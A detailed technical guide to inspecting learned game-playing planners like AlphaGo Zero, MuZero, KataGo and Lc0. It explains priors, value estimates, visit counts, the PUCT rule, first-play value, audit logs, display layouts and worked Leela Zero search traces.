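# Inspecting Learned Planners Through Their Priors, Value Estimates and Visit Counts

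## What a learned planner computes before it acts

A learned planner is a program that chooses actions by searching over possible futures, with trained neural networks guiding the search. The best-known ones play board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way. Independent programmers have since built open-source programs with the same basic design, including KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) for chess.

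At each choice point, where a learned planner must select one action, it also computes how probable each option looked before any search, what result to expect, and how often the search tried each option. An interface can show these numbers, and an auditor can use them to investigate why the system acted as it did and whether a learned component contains a fault (an error in that component, even one that didn't change the action). The numbers look similar on a screen, but a network produces some of them in a single pass, the search accumulates others over hundreds of steps, and a few depend on constants that a programmer picked by hand.

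### The network and the tree

The network takes in a state, such as the stones on a Go board, and returns a policy and a raw value. The policy gives a probability for every legal action. An action's probability before any search is called its action prior, written P. (This term is unrelated to Bayesian priors, as Grill and colleagues (2020) note in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*.) The raw value is the network's estimate of the outcome from that state, also before any search.

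*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, whose raw value is a single number that estimates whether the player to move will win. Lc0's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Its search needs one number per state, so the program converts the three into one. The simplest conversion in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* is the win probability minus the loss probability, which loses information because a certain draw and a 50% chance each of winning and losing both give zero.

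The search tree records the futures examined so far. Its root is the current state, and each branch is an action leading to the next state. For each branch, the program stores the prior P, the visit count N (how many times the search has tried that action) and the search value Q (the average of the raw values found beyond it). Only P comes directly from the network, which supplies it once, when the search first opens the state. The search updates N and Q as it runs. The study cards for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) explain this distinction. Jang, a robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical. The Go program AutoGo displays priors, raw values and search values as separate overlays.

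Both network outputs shrink a search that would otherwise be impossible. A Go player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, and a game can last around 300 moves. The priors steer the search away from most of the available moves, and the raw values let it stop after a few moves instead of playing to the end.

### One simulation

The program repeats a short routine, called a simulation, until its budget runs out. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training.

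Each simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program scores every action with a formula called the PUCT rule and follows the action with the highest score. It repeats this at each state until it reaches one that the tree does not yet contain. It adds that state to the tree, with a branch for each possible action and every new visit count at zero. It then runs the network once on the new state to get priors for the new branches and one raw value. If the game has ended there, a planner that knows the rules uses the actual result instead. Finally, the program works back to the root, adding one to N on each branch it followed and updating each Q with the new value.

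The update is an average. If an action has three visits and a Q of 0.58, and the fourth simulation through it ends in a state worth 0.30, the new Q is (3 × 0.58 + 0.30) / 4, or 0.51. In a two-player game, the program must also switch the point of view at each level, because a state that is good for one side is bad for the other. info-arena's *MCTS Visualiser*, which grows a Connect-4 tree one simulation at a time, labels each Q as seen from the parent state. An auditor should look for such a label in any display, because reading a Q from the wrong side reverses its meaning.

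That visualiser shows the older form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a network. The program estimates a state's value by playing random games from it to the end, and it gives every action the same prior. The documentation of OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a teaching implementation, describes the modern version as replacing the random games with a value network and the uniform prior with a policy network.

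Averaging was an unusual choice for chess. For decades, the strongest programs had used minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of a single line up to the root. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that averaging suits neural networks better because their spurious errors tend to cancel in a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error to the root. This is plausible when the errors fall in both directions. But if the network overrates a whole family of related positions, their average is also too high, and more visits to the same family will not correct it. Q is a refinement of the network's raw value, so an auditor should not treat the two as independent evidence.

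After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the search tree below the move it played, with all its statistics. Some of the visits logged at a new choice point may therefore come from the previous search.

### The PUCT rule

Selection has to return to promising actions and still try neglected ones. The PUCT rule, whose letters Lc0 expands as "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees", does this by adding a bonus to the search value:

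score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the search value of the action being scored, P is its prior, and N is its visit count. Total visits is the sum of the visit counts of all actions at that state. The developers set the constant c, which determines the weight of the bonus relative to Q. The bonus is proportional to the prior. It shrinks quickly as the action is visited and grows slowly, with the square root of total visits, as the other actions are visited.

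Take a choice point with three actions, c = 1.5 and nine visits so far, which makes the square root 3.

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.52 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 3 / 7 = 0.386 | 0.906 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.58 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 3 / 4 = 0.338 | 0.918 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 (provisional) | 1.5 × 0.10 × 3 / 1 = 0.450 | 0.850 |

B has the highest score, so the tenth simulation goes through B. But if the search stopped now, a program that plays its most-visited action would play A. An interface that highlighted only the action with the best Q would highlight B, and a viewer would be puzzled when the program played A.

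If every new evaluation matched the Q already in the table, the tenth visit would go to B, the eleventh to A, and the twelfth to C, whose bonus would have been growing. B's Q would stay 0.06 higher than A's, but because A's prior is twice B's, B would draw level with A in visits only after roughly 240 simulations.

The constant c often changes during a search. When DeepMind published its full AlphaZero paper in 2018, Lc0's developers compared it with their own program and reported that AlphaZero's c grows as the search proceeds (Lc0, 2018). Lc0 had kept c fixed, and the developers suspected that this caused a problem they had seen in long searches, where the program stuck to one move and never switched. DeepMind's later system, MuZero, also increases c during the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019)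 replaces c with 1.25 + log((total visits + 19,653) / 19,652). This value rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits but exceeds 3 at 100,000 visits, so anyone recomputing scores from a long search needs the formula and not just the starting value.

### The first-play value

Action C had no visits, so it had no Q of its own. The 0.40 in the table is its first-play value, also called first-play urgency (FPU), which is the provisional value the program gives to an untried action. Any first-play value above about 0.47 would have sent the tenth simulation to C. With a value of zero, C would have scored 0.45, and the search would have taken far longer to try it.

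Accounts conflict on what value AlphaZero gave unvisited moves. The AlphaGo Zero paper starts every new branch at Q = 0, which means a draw on a scale from −1 to 1 but a loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Lc0's primer treats AlphaZero's zero as a draw, while Lc0's 2018 post interpreted DeepMind's published details as counting unvisited moves as losses. The MuZero paper supports the second interpretation, since it bounds two-player values between 0 and 1 and also starts new branches at zero.

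Lc0 now sets the first-play value of an untried action to the parent state's Q minus an amount that depends on the summed priors of the actions already visited. The reasoning is that untried actions are probably worse than tried ones, and more so the further the search has gone down the list of priors. In the worked example, the average over the nine visits is 0.54, so a first-play value of 0.40 would correspond to a reduction of 0.14.

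A poorly chosen first-play value can show up in the visit counts. The blog post *What the FPU?* (2024) describes a five-in-a-row program whose searches, whenever the second player was to move, contained hundreds of actions with very few visits, usually one. The blogger came to suspect the first-play value. That would explain the pattern, because if the side to move is losing, every tried action soon has a poor Q, each untried one looks better by comparison, and the search samples them all in turn. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes more generally that a large first-play value makes the search try each move once before it exploits any of them. A long row of single visits may therefore reflect the first-play value and carry no information about the moves.

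### Why the most-visited action

Most programs play the action with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q. AlphaZero did this in Silver and colleagues' evaluation matches, and Lc0 and the short Python program in *A Deep Dive into Monte Carlo Tree Search* also choose by visit count.

The usual reason is that Q can be an average of very few evaluations. B's 0.58 averages only three, and a fourth evaluation of 0.30 would lower it to 0.51, below A's value. A large visit count is harder to get by luck, because an action keeps receiving visits only while its score stays high as new evaluations come in.

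The cost is delay. Grill and colleagues point out that when the search discovers a strong continuation, many more simulations may pass before the visit counts reflect it. They also give an exact account of what the counts are approximating. Write y for a probability distribution over the actions. The visit shares track the y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far y departs from the priors. The weight λ equals c × √(total visits) / (number of actions + total visits), which falls as the search goes on. Early in a search the best y therefore stays close to the priors, and later it follows Q.

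For the three actions above, λ is 0.375 and the exact solution is about 0.58 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.07 for C. The visit shares, with the one extra visit per action that Grill and colleagues add for convenience, are 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, so the counts barely lag behind the exact solution here. A leads because, after only nine simulations, the prior still has more influence than the value estimates.

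In 2020 Grill and colleagues modified AlphaZero to use the exact solution instead of the visit counts. The modified version reliably outperformed the original, most clearly when there were few simulations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this solution as essentially the distribution at which all actions have equal scores. The PUCT rule also brings the scores closer together over the course of an ordinary search, so an auditor should not take near-equal scores at the end of a long search for indifference between the actions.

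Programs also sometimes play a less-visited action by design. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero drew its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so in the example it would play B one time in three. A surprising move in a training game may just be a result of this random draw.

### How searches turn into priors

DeepMind started AlphaGo Zero with random weights and let it play itself, with a full search at every move. For each position the program stored the visit shares, written π, and after the game the winner, z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

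(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

plus a penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the raw value v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the priors towards the visit shares. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and those supply the next targets. David Wu, who created KataGo, describes the loop in plainer words in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: the network with search on top plays better than the network alone, and the network then learns to predict that stronger player.

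A prior is therefore partly a record of earlier searches. If the search in the example had stopped at nine visits, its target for the next network would have been 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C. Training on that target pushes C's prior down from 0.10, even though no simulation tried C. Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of visit counts, because the target improves only for actions that the search has sampled. Silver and colleagues counter it in AlphaGo Zero by mixing random noise into the root priors at a 25% weight during self-play, so that any move may be tried. Even so, one cannot tell from a low prior alone whether many searches examined an action and dropped it or hardly any examined it.

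The prior in a log is not always the network's own output. One reason is the noise, and another is the "policy temperature" that Lc0 applies, according to the forum thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, about an open implementation of the algorithm. This temperature is typically above 1, which flattens the network's probabilities before the search uses them. The same thread argues that the training target should be the plain visit shares, however much randomness the program uses to pick moves, and that the AlphaGo Zero paper is misleading because it writes π for both the training target and the probabilities used to pick moves.

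In 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-prior move without search, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on this scale corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The priors had absorbed enough of the search to play strong Go, but searching still added 2,130 points. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang estimates that such a system can now be built with a few thousand dollars of rented computing, whereas DeepMind spent millions.

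Jang also tried training without the visit targets. The program still searched to choose its moves, but the policy learned only from the moves of games it had won, and it levelled off at about a 50% win rate against KataGo. Most wins between evenly matched players are luck, so most of the copied moves taught the policy nothing, whereas visit targets correct it at every position.

The raw value has no such help. Wu notes that a game gives feedback on moves throughout but has only one final result, so in a plain AlphaZero setup the network learns to predict the winner more slowly, and from noisier data, than it learns to predict moves. KataGo compensates by playing more games and training move prediction on fewer positions from each. In systems without that correction, there is some reason to suspect the raw value before the prior.

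### With rules, with a learned model, or without search

To follow a branch, a program must determine the next state. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do this with a simulator inside the search, which uses the rules of the game to produce each next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. Every position in the tree could therefore arise in a real game, even if the priors, values or search settings are wrong.

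MuZero also learns its transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and the actions taken. The predictions are latent states, internal vectors with no built-in human meaning. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the program check only at the root which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree, only the low priors that the network has learned to give illegal moves steer the search away from them, and the search can continue past the end of the game. Errors in the transition model can therefore make Q wrong even where the network would evaluate every real state well.

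Using a learned model did little harm in Go. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, and its model remained effective in ten-second searches even though searches during training had lasted only about a tenth of a second. On Atari video games, the gains from search stopped at around 100 simulations, which the MuZero paper tentatively attributes to a less accurate model.

Other systems act without any explicit search. R2D2, the strongest Atari system before MuZero, learns from experience to estimate the value of each action directly and builds no tree when it acts. Language models that generate one token after another without a search tree are also in this group. These systems have no visit counts or search values to inspect, only the network's outputs for the current state.

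Whether a network is part of a planner depends on how its operators run it. AlphaGo Zero's network is part of one when it guides a search, but not when the system simply plays the move with the highest prior. MuZero performed well on Atari even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had internalised the benefits of search. An auditor of this single-simulation setup would see priors shaped by many past searches but would have no current search to compare them with.

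## What to record and how to show it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, contains an early version of the display an auditor needs. It shows one position from an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui, with AlphaGo to move, on six copies of the board. One gives the priors as percentages, and another gives the raw value of the position after each possible move. Two give search values, a fifth gives the share of simulations that tried each move, and the last shows the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides according to the search. On all but the last board, an orange circle marks the highest number, so a reader can see where the network's top move differs from the search's.

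The search values take up two boards because the 2016 AlphaGo evaluated each new position twice, once with its value network and once by playing a quick game to the end, and then averaged the results. An auditor who sees only a blended value and finds it wrong can't tell which evaluator caused the error. That reason for separating the two values still holds, even though DeepMind dropped the quick games in AlphaGo Zero.

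The figure omits priors of 0.1% or less, which are the ones needed to check whether the network had nearly ruled out a good move. A principal variation shows how the program would play both sides, and a human opponent may play differently. Fan Hui's reply in the game differed from the one in AlphaGo's principal variation, though he said afterwards that he preferred AlphaGo's.

### What current tools show

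Other software sends KataGo's analysis engine a position and receives a list of searched moves, each with its prior, visits, search value (under the name "winrate"), expected score lead and principal variation. The engine reports a raw value for the current position but not for each move, so an auditor who wants raw values for the moves must submit the position after each one separately. Version 1.16 added a measure of KataGo's propensity to choose each move (KataGo, 2025), which helps when the program doesn't simply play the most-visited one.

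Lc0 can print a line of statistics for every legal move, though this option is off by default. In each line, N, P and Q have the same meanings as in the PUCT rule, U is the exploration bonus, and V is the raw value after the move. The labels confuse people. When jp, Zulli and cma6 (2019) tried to decode a line in the chess forum thread *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation*, one of them guessed that V stood for visits. An Lc0 developer eventually posted a line with every item annotated.

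The teacher mode of AutoGo, Jang's 2026 program, is closer to the AlphaGo figure. The user picks one of four overlays from a menu, and the program shows the overlay's number on the board for each of its top moves.

| Display | Prior | Raw value | Search value | Search effort | Principal variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo figure | Moves above 0.1% | After each move | Network and quick games separately | Share of simulations | One |
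| KataGo | Searched moves; all moves on request | Current position | Searched moves | Visits | One per searched move |
| Lc0 | All moves | After each move | All moves | Visits, including those in progress | In its ordinary output |
| AutoGo | Top moves | After each top move | Top moves | Maximum depth | None |

An auditor needs visit counts as well as maximum depth. Depth is at best a rough guide to how much the search explored a move, although AutoGo's help text treats a low maximum depth as a sign of little exploration. Each simulation can add one step to a line, so 20 visits to a forced sequence can reach a depth of 20, while a position with many reasonable replies may take hundreds of visits to reach a depth of five.

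### The audit record

A screen can omit numbers as long as the log keeps them. For someone else to repeat a search and check it, the log must include at least the following.

| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| State | The position, the player to move, the earlier moves and the rules |
| Program and network | The program's version and build, and the exact network file |
| Search settings | Simulations, threads, batch size, PUCT constants, first-play value, policy temperature and noise |
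| Randomness | The seed, and any random rotation or reflection of the board |
| Each legal action | Prior, raw value, search value and visit count |
| Decision | The action played and the rule that selected it |

Earlier moves can affect a network's output even in a game where the whole board is visible. Lc0's network takes in the seven previous positions along with the current one. KataGo's network can also use recent moves, but its analysis engine normally ignores them so that move order won't bias the result. An auditor who loads a position from a finished game may therefore get different numbers from those the program computed during play, even if nothing is malfunctioning.

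It is easy to record the wrong program or network version. For about 12 hours in May 2026, some Windows users who downloaded a new KataGo release got version 1.16.4 instead, according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). KaTrain, a Go training program, comes with its own copy of KataGo, but its developers found that Macs with Apple's own chips had never used that copy. Hosted services can change the network without any action by the user. When KataGo released a network based on transformers, AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announced that its servers had already switched, with the same number of simulations as before, so a log of only the simulation count would not show the change. It's safer to query the running engine, and KataGo has commands that return its version, the exact build and the name of each loaded network.

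A random seed alone may not be enough to reproduce a search. With several threads, the order in which evaluations finish can change which branch the program tries next. An auditor who needs an exact repeat should use one thread and fixed batches, and stop the search by simulation count instead of time. KataGo also rotates or reflects the board at random before running the network, and stores the results in a cache. Its documentation recommends clearing the cache between runs to see how much the results vary. If exact repetition is impossible, the spread over ten fresh searches is a good substitute, and it shows whether a difference of 0.01 between two moves is larger than the variation between searches.

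The record should cover untried actions too. A sample response in KataGo's documentation lists four moves whose priors add up to 0.928. The remaining 7% belongs to moves the search never tried, which the response omits unless the user requests the full policy. For an untried action, the log should leave the search value blank instead of storing a zero or the first-play value.

### Settings that change the numbers

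Lc0 normally adds exploration noise to the root priors only in training, but by default it always applies a policy temperature. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the current default as 1.36. At that setting, network probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become priors of about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The least likely move's prior rises by about 40% before the search begins, so two logs from the same network will appear to come from different networks if their temperatures differ.

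When a program reuses its tree, a budget of 800 simulations might end with 1,100 visits at the root because some were inherited from the previous turn. The log should record each action's visit count at both the start and end of the search. An action with 300 inherited visits and 10 new ones was explored often on the last turn but may no longer look promising.

Merging duplicate positions makes visit counts harder to interpret. In many games, two different orders of moves lead to the same position, which a plain tree stores twice. In 2022, KataGo began to merge these copies, which saves work but means that a position can have more visits than the move that led to it. For example, if the search selects a move 40 times but most simulations reach the resulting position by another route, that position might have 900 visits. KataGo reports the 40 as "edgeVisits", which shows how much effort the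 search chose to put into the move, and the 900 as "visits", which shows how much evaluation supports the position's value. Lc0 still builds a plain tree by default, but Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.32.0* offers merging as a preview. Jung (2026) reported in *Lc0 Status Update* that the developers had improved the merging version by April 2026 but hadn't decided whether to make it the default.

When several moves are mirror images of one another, KataGo can also search only one and copy its statistics to the rest. A field marks the copies, and without it an auditor might count one search result as several independent ones.

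Each value also needs a record of which player's chances it measures. KataGo's analysis engine lets users choose the player in a configuration file. KataGo's published opening books always give Black's chances, and AutoGo's search values give those of the person at the board. A program that combines these sources must first convert their values to the same player's point of view. To switch players, it subtracts the value from 1 on a 0-to-1 scale or reverses the sign on Lc0's −1-to-1 scale.

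### What an outcome distribution adds

Suppose a network predicts win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 after one action, and 0.60, 0 and 0.40 after another. If a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is 0.60 in both cases. A display of expected scores would show the actions as equal, although the second is four times as likely to lose. A player who needs only a draw would succeed 90% of the time with the first action and 60% with the second. For a player who has to win, the figures are 30% and 60%.

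Lc0's networks have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from a championship match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. A single number near zero would fit both games, but the three probabilities distinguish them. In one game, Stockfish's evaluation was exactly level from move 22 onwards, but Lc0 put the probability of a draw below one half until about move 50 and gave both sides real winning chances. In the other, Lc0 predicted a draw from early on.

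The log should note whether the win, draw and loss probabilities come from the network or from a conversion. Stockfish displays all three, but *Chess Strategy Using WDL Numbers* (2023) points out that the engine calculates them from its ordinary evaluation with a formula, so they add no independent information.

Even Lc0's distribution may not be the network's own prediction. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes settings that reshape the distribution for players of given strengths. One of them, called contempt, adjusts the search's values as if one side were stronger. It doesn't change the priors, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions before relying on the result. Another setting controls whether Lc0 includes this adjustment in the displayed score or tries to remove it. An auditor who didn't know about these settings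 could easily mistake a deliberate bias for an overconfident network.

### Overlays, trees and lists

A board overlay is the easiest display to read, because each number appears where the move would go. It works well for Go, where most moves are single points. Chess needs arrows, since two pieces can sometimes reach the same square. A pass in Go has no point on the board. KataGo adds it as an extra entry at the end of its policy, which one of its commands omitted until a fix in 2021. AutoGo shows its overlays one at a time, so a user has to remember the priors while looking at the search values, though comparing the two is often the reason for opening the display.

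Overlays also show only the next move. A node-link tree, which draws states as circles and actions as lines between them, shows the replies too. Info-arena's Connect-4 visualiser and the tree interface for Tug of War, a strategy game built for research, both use this layout. An auditor can use it to find the reply that made a promising move's value fall. But a search of 800 simulations can add 800 states, and a Go position can have more than 300 branches at the root. A readable drawing has to omit most of them, and the reader then can't tell a hidden branch from one the search never tried. If the program merges identical positions, a tree drawing also repeats them, so the visits appear to add up to more than the search performed.

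A collapsed list gives each action one row, with room for its prior, raw value, search value and visits, and hides the search tree below that action until the user opens the row. This can hide close alternatives deeper in the tree. If the opponent's two best replies have 51% and 49% of the visits, the principal variation in the row includes only the first, and the reader can't tell that the second had nearly as many visits. The row order can also mislead readers. KataGo's opening books rank moves by a mixture of win rate, score, uncertainty and prior, so the top row need not be the best in any one column. By default, Lc0 sends only one principal variation to a chess interface, which reduces the list to a single row.

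The list is the best starting point for an audit if it includes every legal action and can be sorted by any column. The most common task is comparing actions on all four numbers, which neither of the other layouts handles well. A tree is worth opening once the auditor has a question from the list about a particular reply.

### General reinforcement-learning debuggers

Most debugging tools for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, cover systems that act without a search. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) presents a prototype with linked views of states, actions and rewards. Clicking on a moment in a graph of the state brings up the matching image of the environment, such as a frame from the video game Pong. Another view projects the program's stored experiences onto a plane, where a user can see how varied they are. The paper describes the design but doesn't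 test whether it helps anyone find an error.

In *RLInspect*, Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) look at the training process instead of single decisions. They trained a program on Cartpole, a task in which it balances a pole on a moving cart. From about episode 650, the program's choices became less certain and changed more between updates. A graph of the gradients (the signals that adjust the network's weights) showed them shrinking almost to zero between episodes 666 and 672, while the rewards became more erratic. A display of one choice point would show none of this. Once an auditor has found that a learned planner's network went wrong, such graphs could help explain when it did.

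RLInspect measures confidence as one minus the entropy of the action probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all actions are equally likely and 1 means a single action has all the probability. In the three-action example from the previous section, confidence is 0.18 for the priors and 0.42 for the visit shares after nine simulations, so a planner's confidence graph would need a label identifying the distribution used. Confidence probably need not approach 1 in every well-behaved training run, although Kalra and colleagues argue that it should. They compute the probabilities from the action values with a softmax, which never gives one action all the probability while the values are finite, and two equally good actions should keep equal probabilities however long training lasts.

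Neither tool records visit counts, search values or the states searched. A user could plot a planner's final actions and rewards in either one, but a move that the search selected despite a low prior from the network would look the same as one with a high prior.

### Checks before blaming the model

Simple arithmetic checks can catch many faulty displays. The priors of all legal actions should sum to 1 and stay fixed while the search runs. Win, draw and loss probabilities should also sum to 1, or to 1,000 in Lc0's output, which uses thousandths. In a plain search, an action with exactly one visit should have a search value equal to the raw value of the state it leads to.

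The actions' visits should add up to one less than the root's total, because the first visit evaluates the root itself. In KataGo's sample response, the four moves have 495, 2, 1 and 1 visits, and the root has 500. The moves' average win rate, weighted by visits, is 0.8672, and the root's is 0.8673. Small differences in win rate are normal because the root's average includes its own evaluation and KataGo gives some visits more weight. If the search merges positions, the total matches only when it counts just the visits that passed through each move.

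Recomputing the exploration bonus tests several columns at once. Under the PUCT rule, U × (1 + N) / P should be the same for every action at a choice point, where U is the bonus, N the visit count and P the prior. Leela Chess Zero's 2019 documentation includes a table for the 20 possible first moves in chess. Using N alone, the result ranges from 66 to 85. A second number beside each N counts visits that other threads had started but not finished, and adding it to N gives about 98 for all 20 moves. An auditor who didn't know about unfinished visits would have wrongly reported a fault in the search.

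Mistakes about the point of view can pass all of these tests. In KataGo's sample response, the search spent 495 of its 500 visits on a move with a win rate of 0.867, while the other three moves have win rates of about 0.94. These values make sense if they are Black's chances and it is White's turn, because White is choosing the move that keeps them lowest. Black is listed in the response as the player to move, but the query printed with it ends with a Black move, so it should be White's turn. A reader who assumed that Black was to move could conclude that the planner was broken.

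The column of lower confidence bounds also supports this reading. KataGo gives each move a bound, a cautious estimate that should be below the win rate for the player who is choosing. In the sample every bound is above the win rate, by exactly 1 for the three barely searched moves, as we would expect if the program had subtracted a margin from White's chances and then converted the result to Black's.

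Until a fix in 2021, KataGo's analysis engine sometimes reported the root's values from the wrong player's perspective. An auditor can quickly test for this error by submitting a position in which one player, say Black, is overwhelmingly ahead, once with each player to move. If the display is supposed to show Black's chances, both values should be close to 1. If either is close to 0, the auditor should fix the display before drawing any conclusion about the network.

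## Reading one decision and testing the diagnosis

Once a display passes these checks, an auditor can ask why the planner chose a particular action. The most detailed public example comes from Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. In Spight and xela's *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread from January 2020, xela printed the arithmetic behind 100 simulations and explained it line by line. KataGo's networks have since become much stronger than Leela Zero's, but both programs explore with a version of the PUCT rule, so the trace is still worth studying.

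### One search, step by step

It is Black's turn, and a fight is under way along the top edge of the board. Leela Zero's network number 157 gives the position a raw value of 0.44, a 44% chance that Black wins. Its two highest priors are 0.45 for P18 (column P, row 18), in the middle of the fight, and 0.29 for P2, on the opposite side of the board.

On the first simulation every move has the same score. No move has any visits yet, so the exploration bonus is zero, and each move takes the root's 0.44 as its first-play value. The program breaks the tie by prior and tries P18. The network values the resulting position at 0.30 for White, which is 0.70 for Black.

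On the second simulation the two scores are far apart.

| Move | Value used | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P18 | 0.70 (one evaluation) | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| P2 | 0.27 (first-play value) | 0.11 | 0.38 |

P2 has the larger bonus despite its lower prior because the program hasn't visited it. But its first-play value has dropped from 0.44 to 0.27. Leela Zero lowers this value by a constant times the square root of the summed priors of the moves already visited, and the printed numbers imply a constant of 0.25 (0.44 − 0.25 × √0.45 = 0.27). So 0.17 of the 0.40 gap comes from this formula, before the network has evaluated P2.

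The updates are plain averages, although xela attributes one of them to "magic calculations". After the first simulation, the root's value is 0.57, the average of 0.44 and 0.70. The second simulation continues from P18 to a White reply at O18, which the network rates at 0.44 for Black. P18's search value therefore falls to 0.57, the average of 0.70 and 0.44.

The search chooses P18 for the first 13 simulations. Meanwhile, P2's first-play value stays at 0.27, while its bonus grows with the square root of total visits, from 0.11 to roughly 0.38. (Leela Zero adds some terms to the basic formula, so the last figure is approximate.) That is enough for the search to choose P2 on the fourteenth simulation. Someone who opened the display just before then would have seen that P2 had a prior of 0.29 and no visits, and might have concluded that the search had rejected it.

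A more striking case comes two moves deeper, when it is Black's turn again. After P18, the search soon settles on O19 as White's main reply, and 79 of the 100 simulations reach that position.

| Black's next move | Prior | Visits | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.24 | 6 | 7 to 35 |
| O18 | 0.23 | 20 | 8 to 40 |
| B16 | 0.11 | 1 | 22 |
| P17 | 0.08 | 3 | 29 to 32 |
| N4 | 0.06 | 1 | 39 |
| P19 | 0.06 | 47 | 41 to 100 |

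The search tries P2 first and gets a value of 0.41 for Black. O18 gets a slightly higher value, 0.44. The search doesn't try P19 until simulation 41, and even then its merit isn't obvious, because it depends on a second low-prior move, N19, two moves later. When the search reaches N19 at simulation 52, the network estimates White's chance of winning at only 5.6%. The position after N19 gets 34 visits.

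N4 and P19 have the same prior, but N4 got one visit and P19 got 47. The prior delayed P19, which got its visits because of what the search found afterwards. Averaging added to the delay, because one good evaluation barely changes a search value that already includes many worse ones.

After 40 simulations of this search, Black's best reply had a 6% prior and no visits. This is one of five patterns that auditors will often see, and each has more than one possible explanation.

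### A high prior that the search overturns

It looks as if the network's first choice was wrong and the search corrected it. Ladders are a good test of this explanation. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group at every move while the other player extends it diagonally across the board. The capture fails if the group reaches a friendly stone, so the outcome can depend on a single stone some 60 moves away. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a follow-up thread, xela gave seven Leela Zero networks 2,000 simulations each in a position where the ladder fails, so starting it at G4 is a mistake. Five of the results show the range. A block is a group of layers, so more blocks mean a larger network.

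| Network | Prior of G4 | Visits to G4 | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (5 blocks) | 0.57 | 494 | C3, prior 0.03 |
| 116 (10 blocks) | 0.47 | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 (15 blocks) | 0.93 | 1,983 | G4 |
| 173 (20 blocks) | 0.82 | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 (40 blocks) | 0.03 | 4 | H3, prior 0.28 |

With network 57, the search overturned a bad prior. After a little over 500 simulations, it had followed the ladder far enough to switch to a move with a prior of only 3%. With the three middle networks, the prior and the search both favored the mistake. With network 116, the search spent 34 visits on the escape, but the network still gave White a 79% chance several steps into the ladder, and the search went no further. Agreement between prior and search is weak evidence that a move is good, because the same network produces both the prior and the values that the search averages.

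The search can also overturn a good prior. In another of xela's positions, the ladder works and White should start it. Network 45, the weakest of the seven, gave that move its highest prior, 0.28. The search then misplayed the ladder in its own tree and switched to a worse move. To tell whether the search overturned a good prior or a bad one, an auditor needs to check whether both sides' moves make sense in the line that caused the switch.

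### A low prior with few visits

This pattern means the search has hardly tested the action. The action may well be bad, since most low-prior moves are, but the display can't show that it is.

In 2017, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the earlier Go program Leela, described the problem in a mailing-list discussion that began with Yamashita's *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (2017). He said that moves with priors below about 0.1% don't get searched in practice, even though enough simulations would in principle reach every move, and that he regularly saw positions where one of them was the winning move. In the example he posted, the network gave Black's move at F11 a prior of 99.9%. Leela searched, found that Black was losing, and resigned, although Black could have won by half a point by playing O16.

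The PUCT rule explains why the search takes so long to try such a move. Suppose an untried action has a first-play value 0.10 below the leading action's score, and c is fixed at 1.5. The bonus makes up the difference after two simulations if the action's prior is 6%, but only after about 700,000 if it is 0.008%.

Correct moves can have priors that low. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older 40-block network gave the correct move priors of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. Even these were higher than the priors of almost all the other moves on the board, so it makes sense for an auditor to test unvisited actions in order of prior, highest first.

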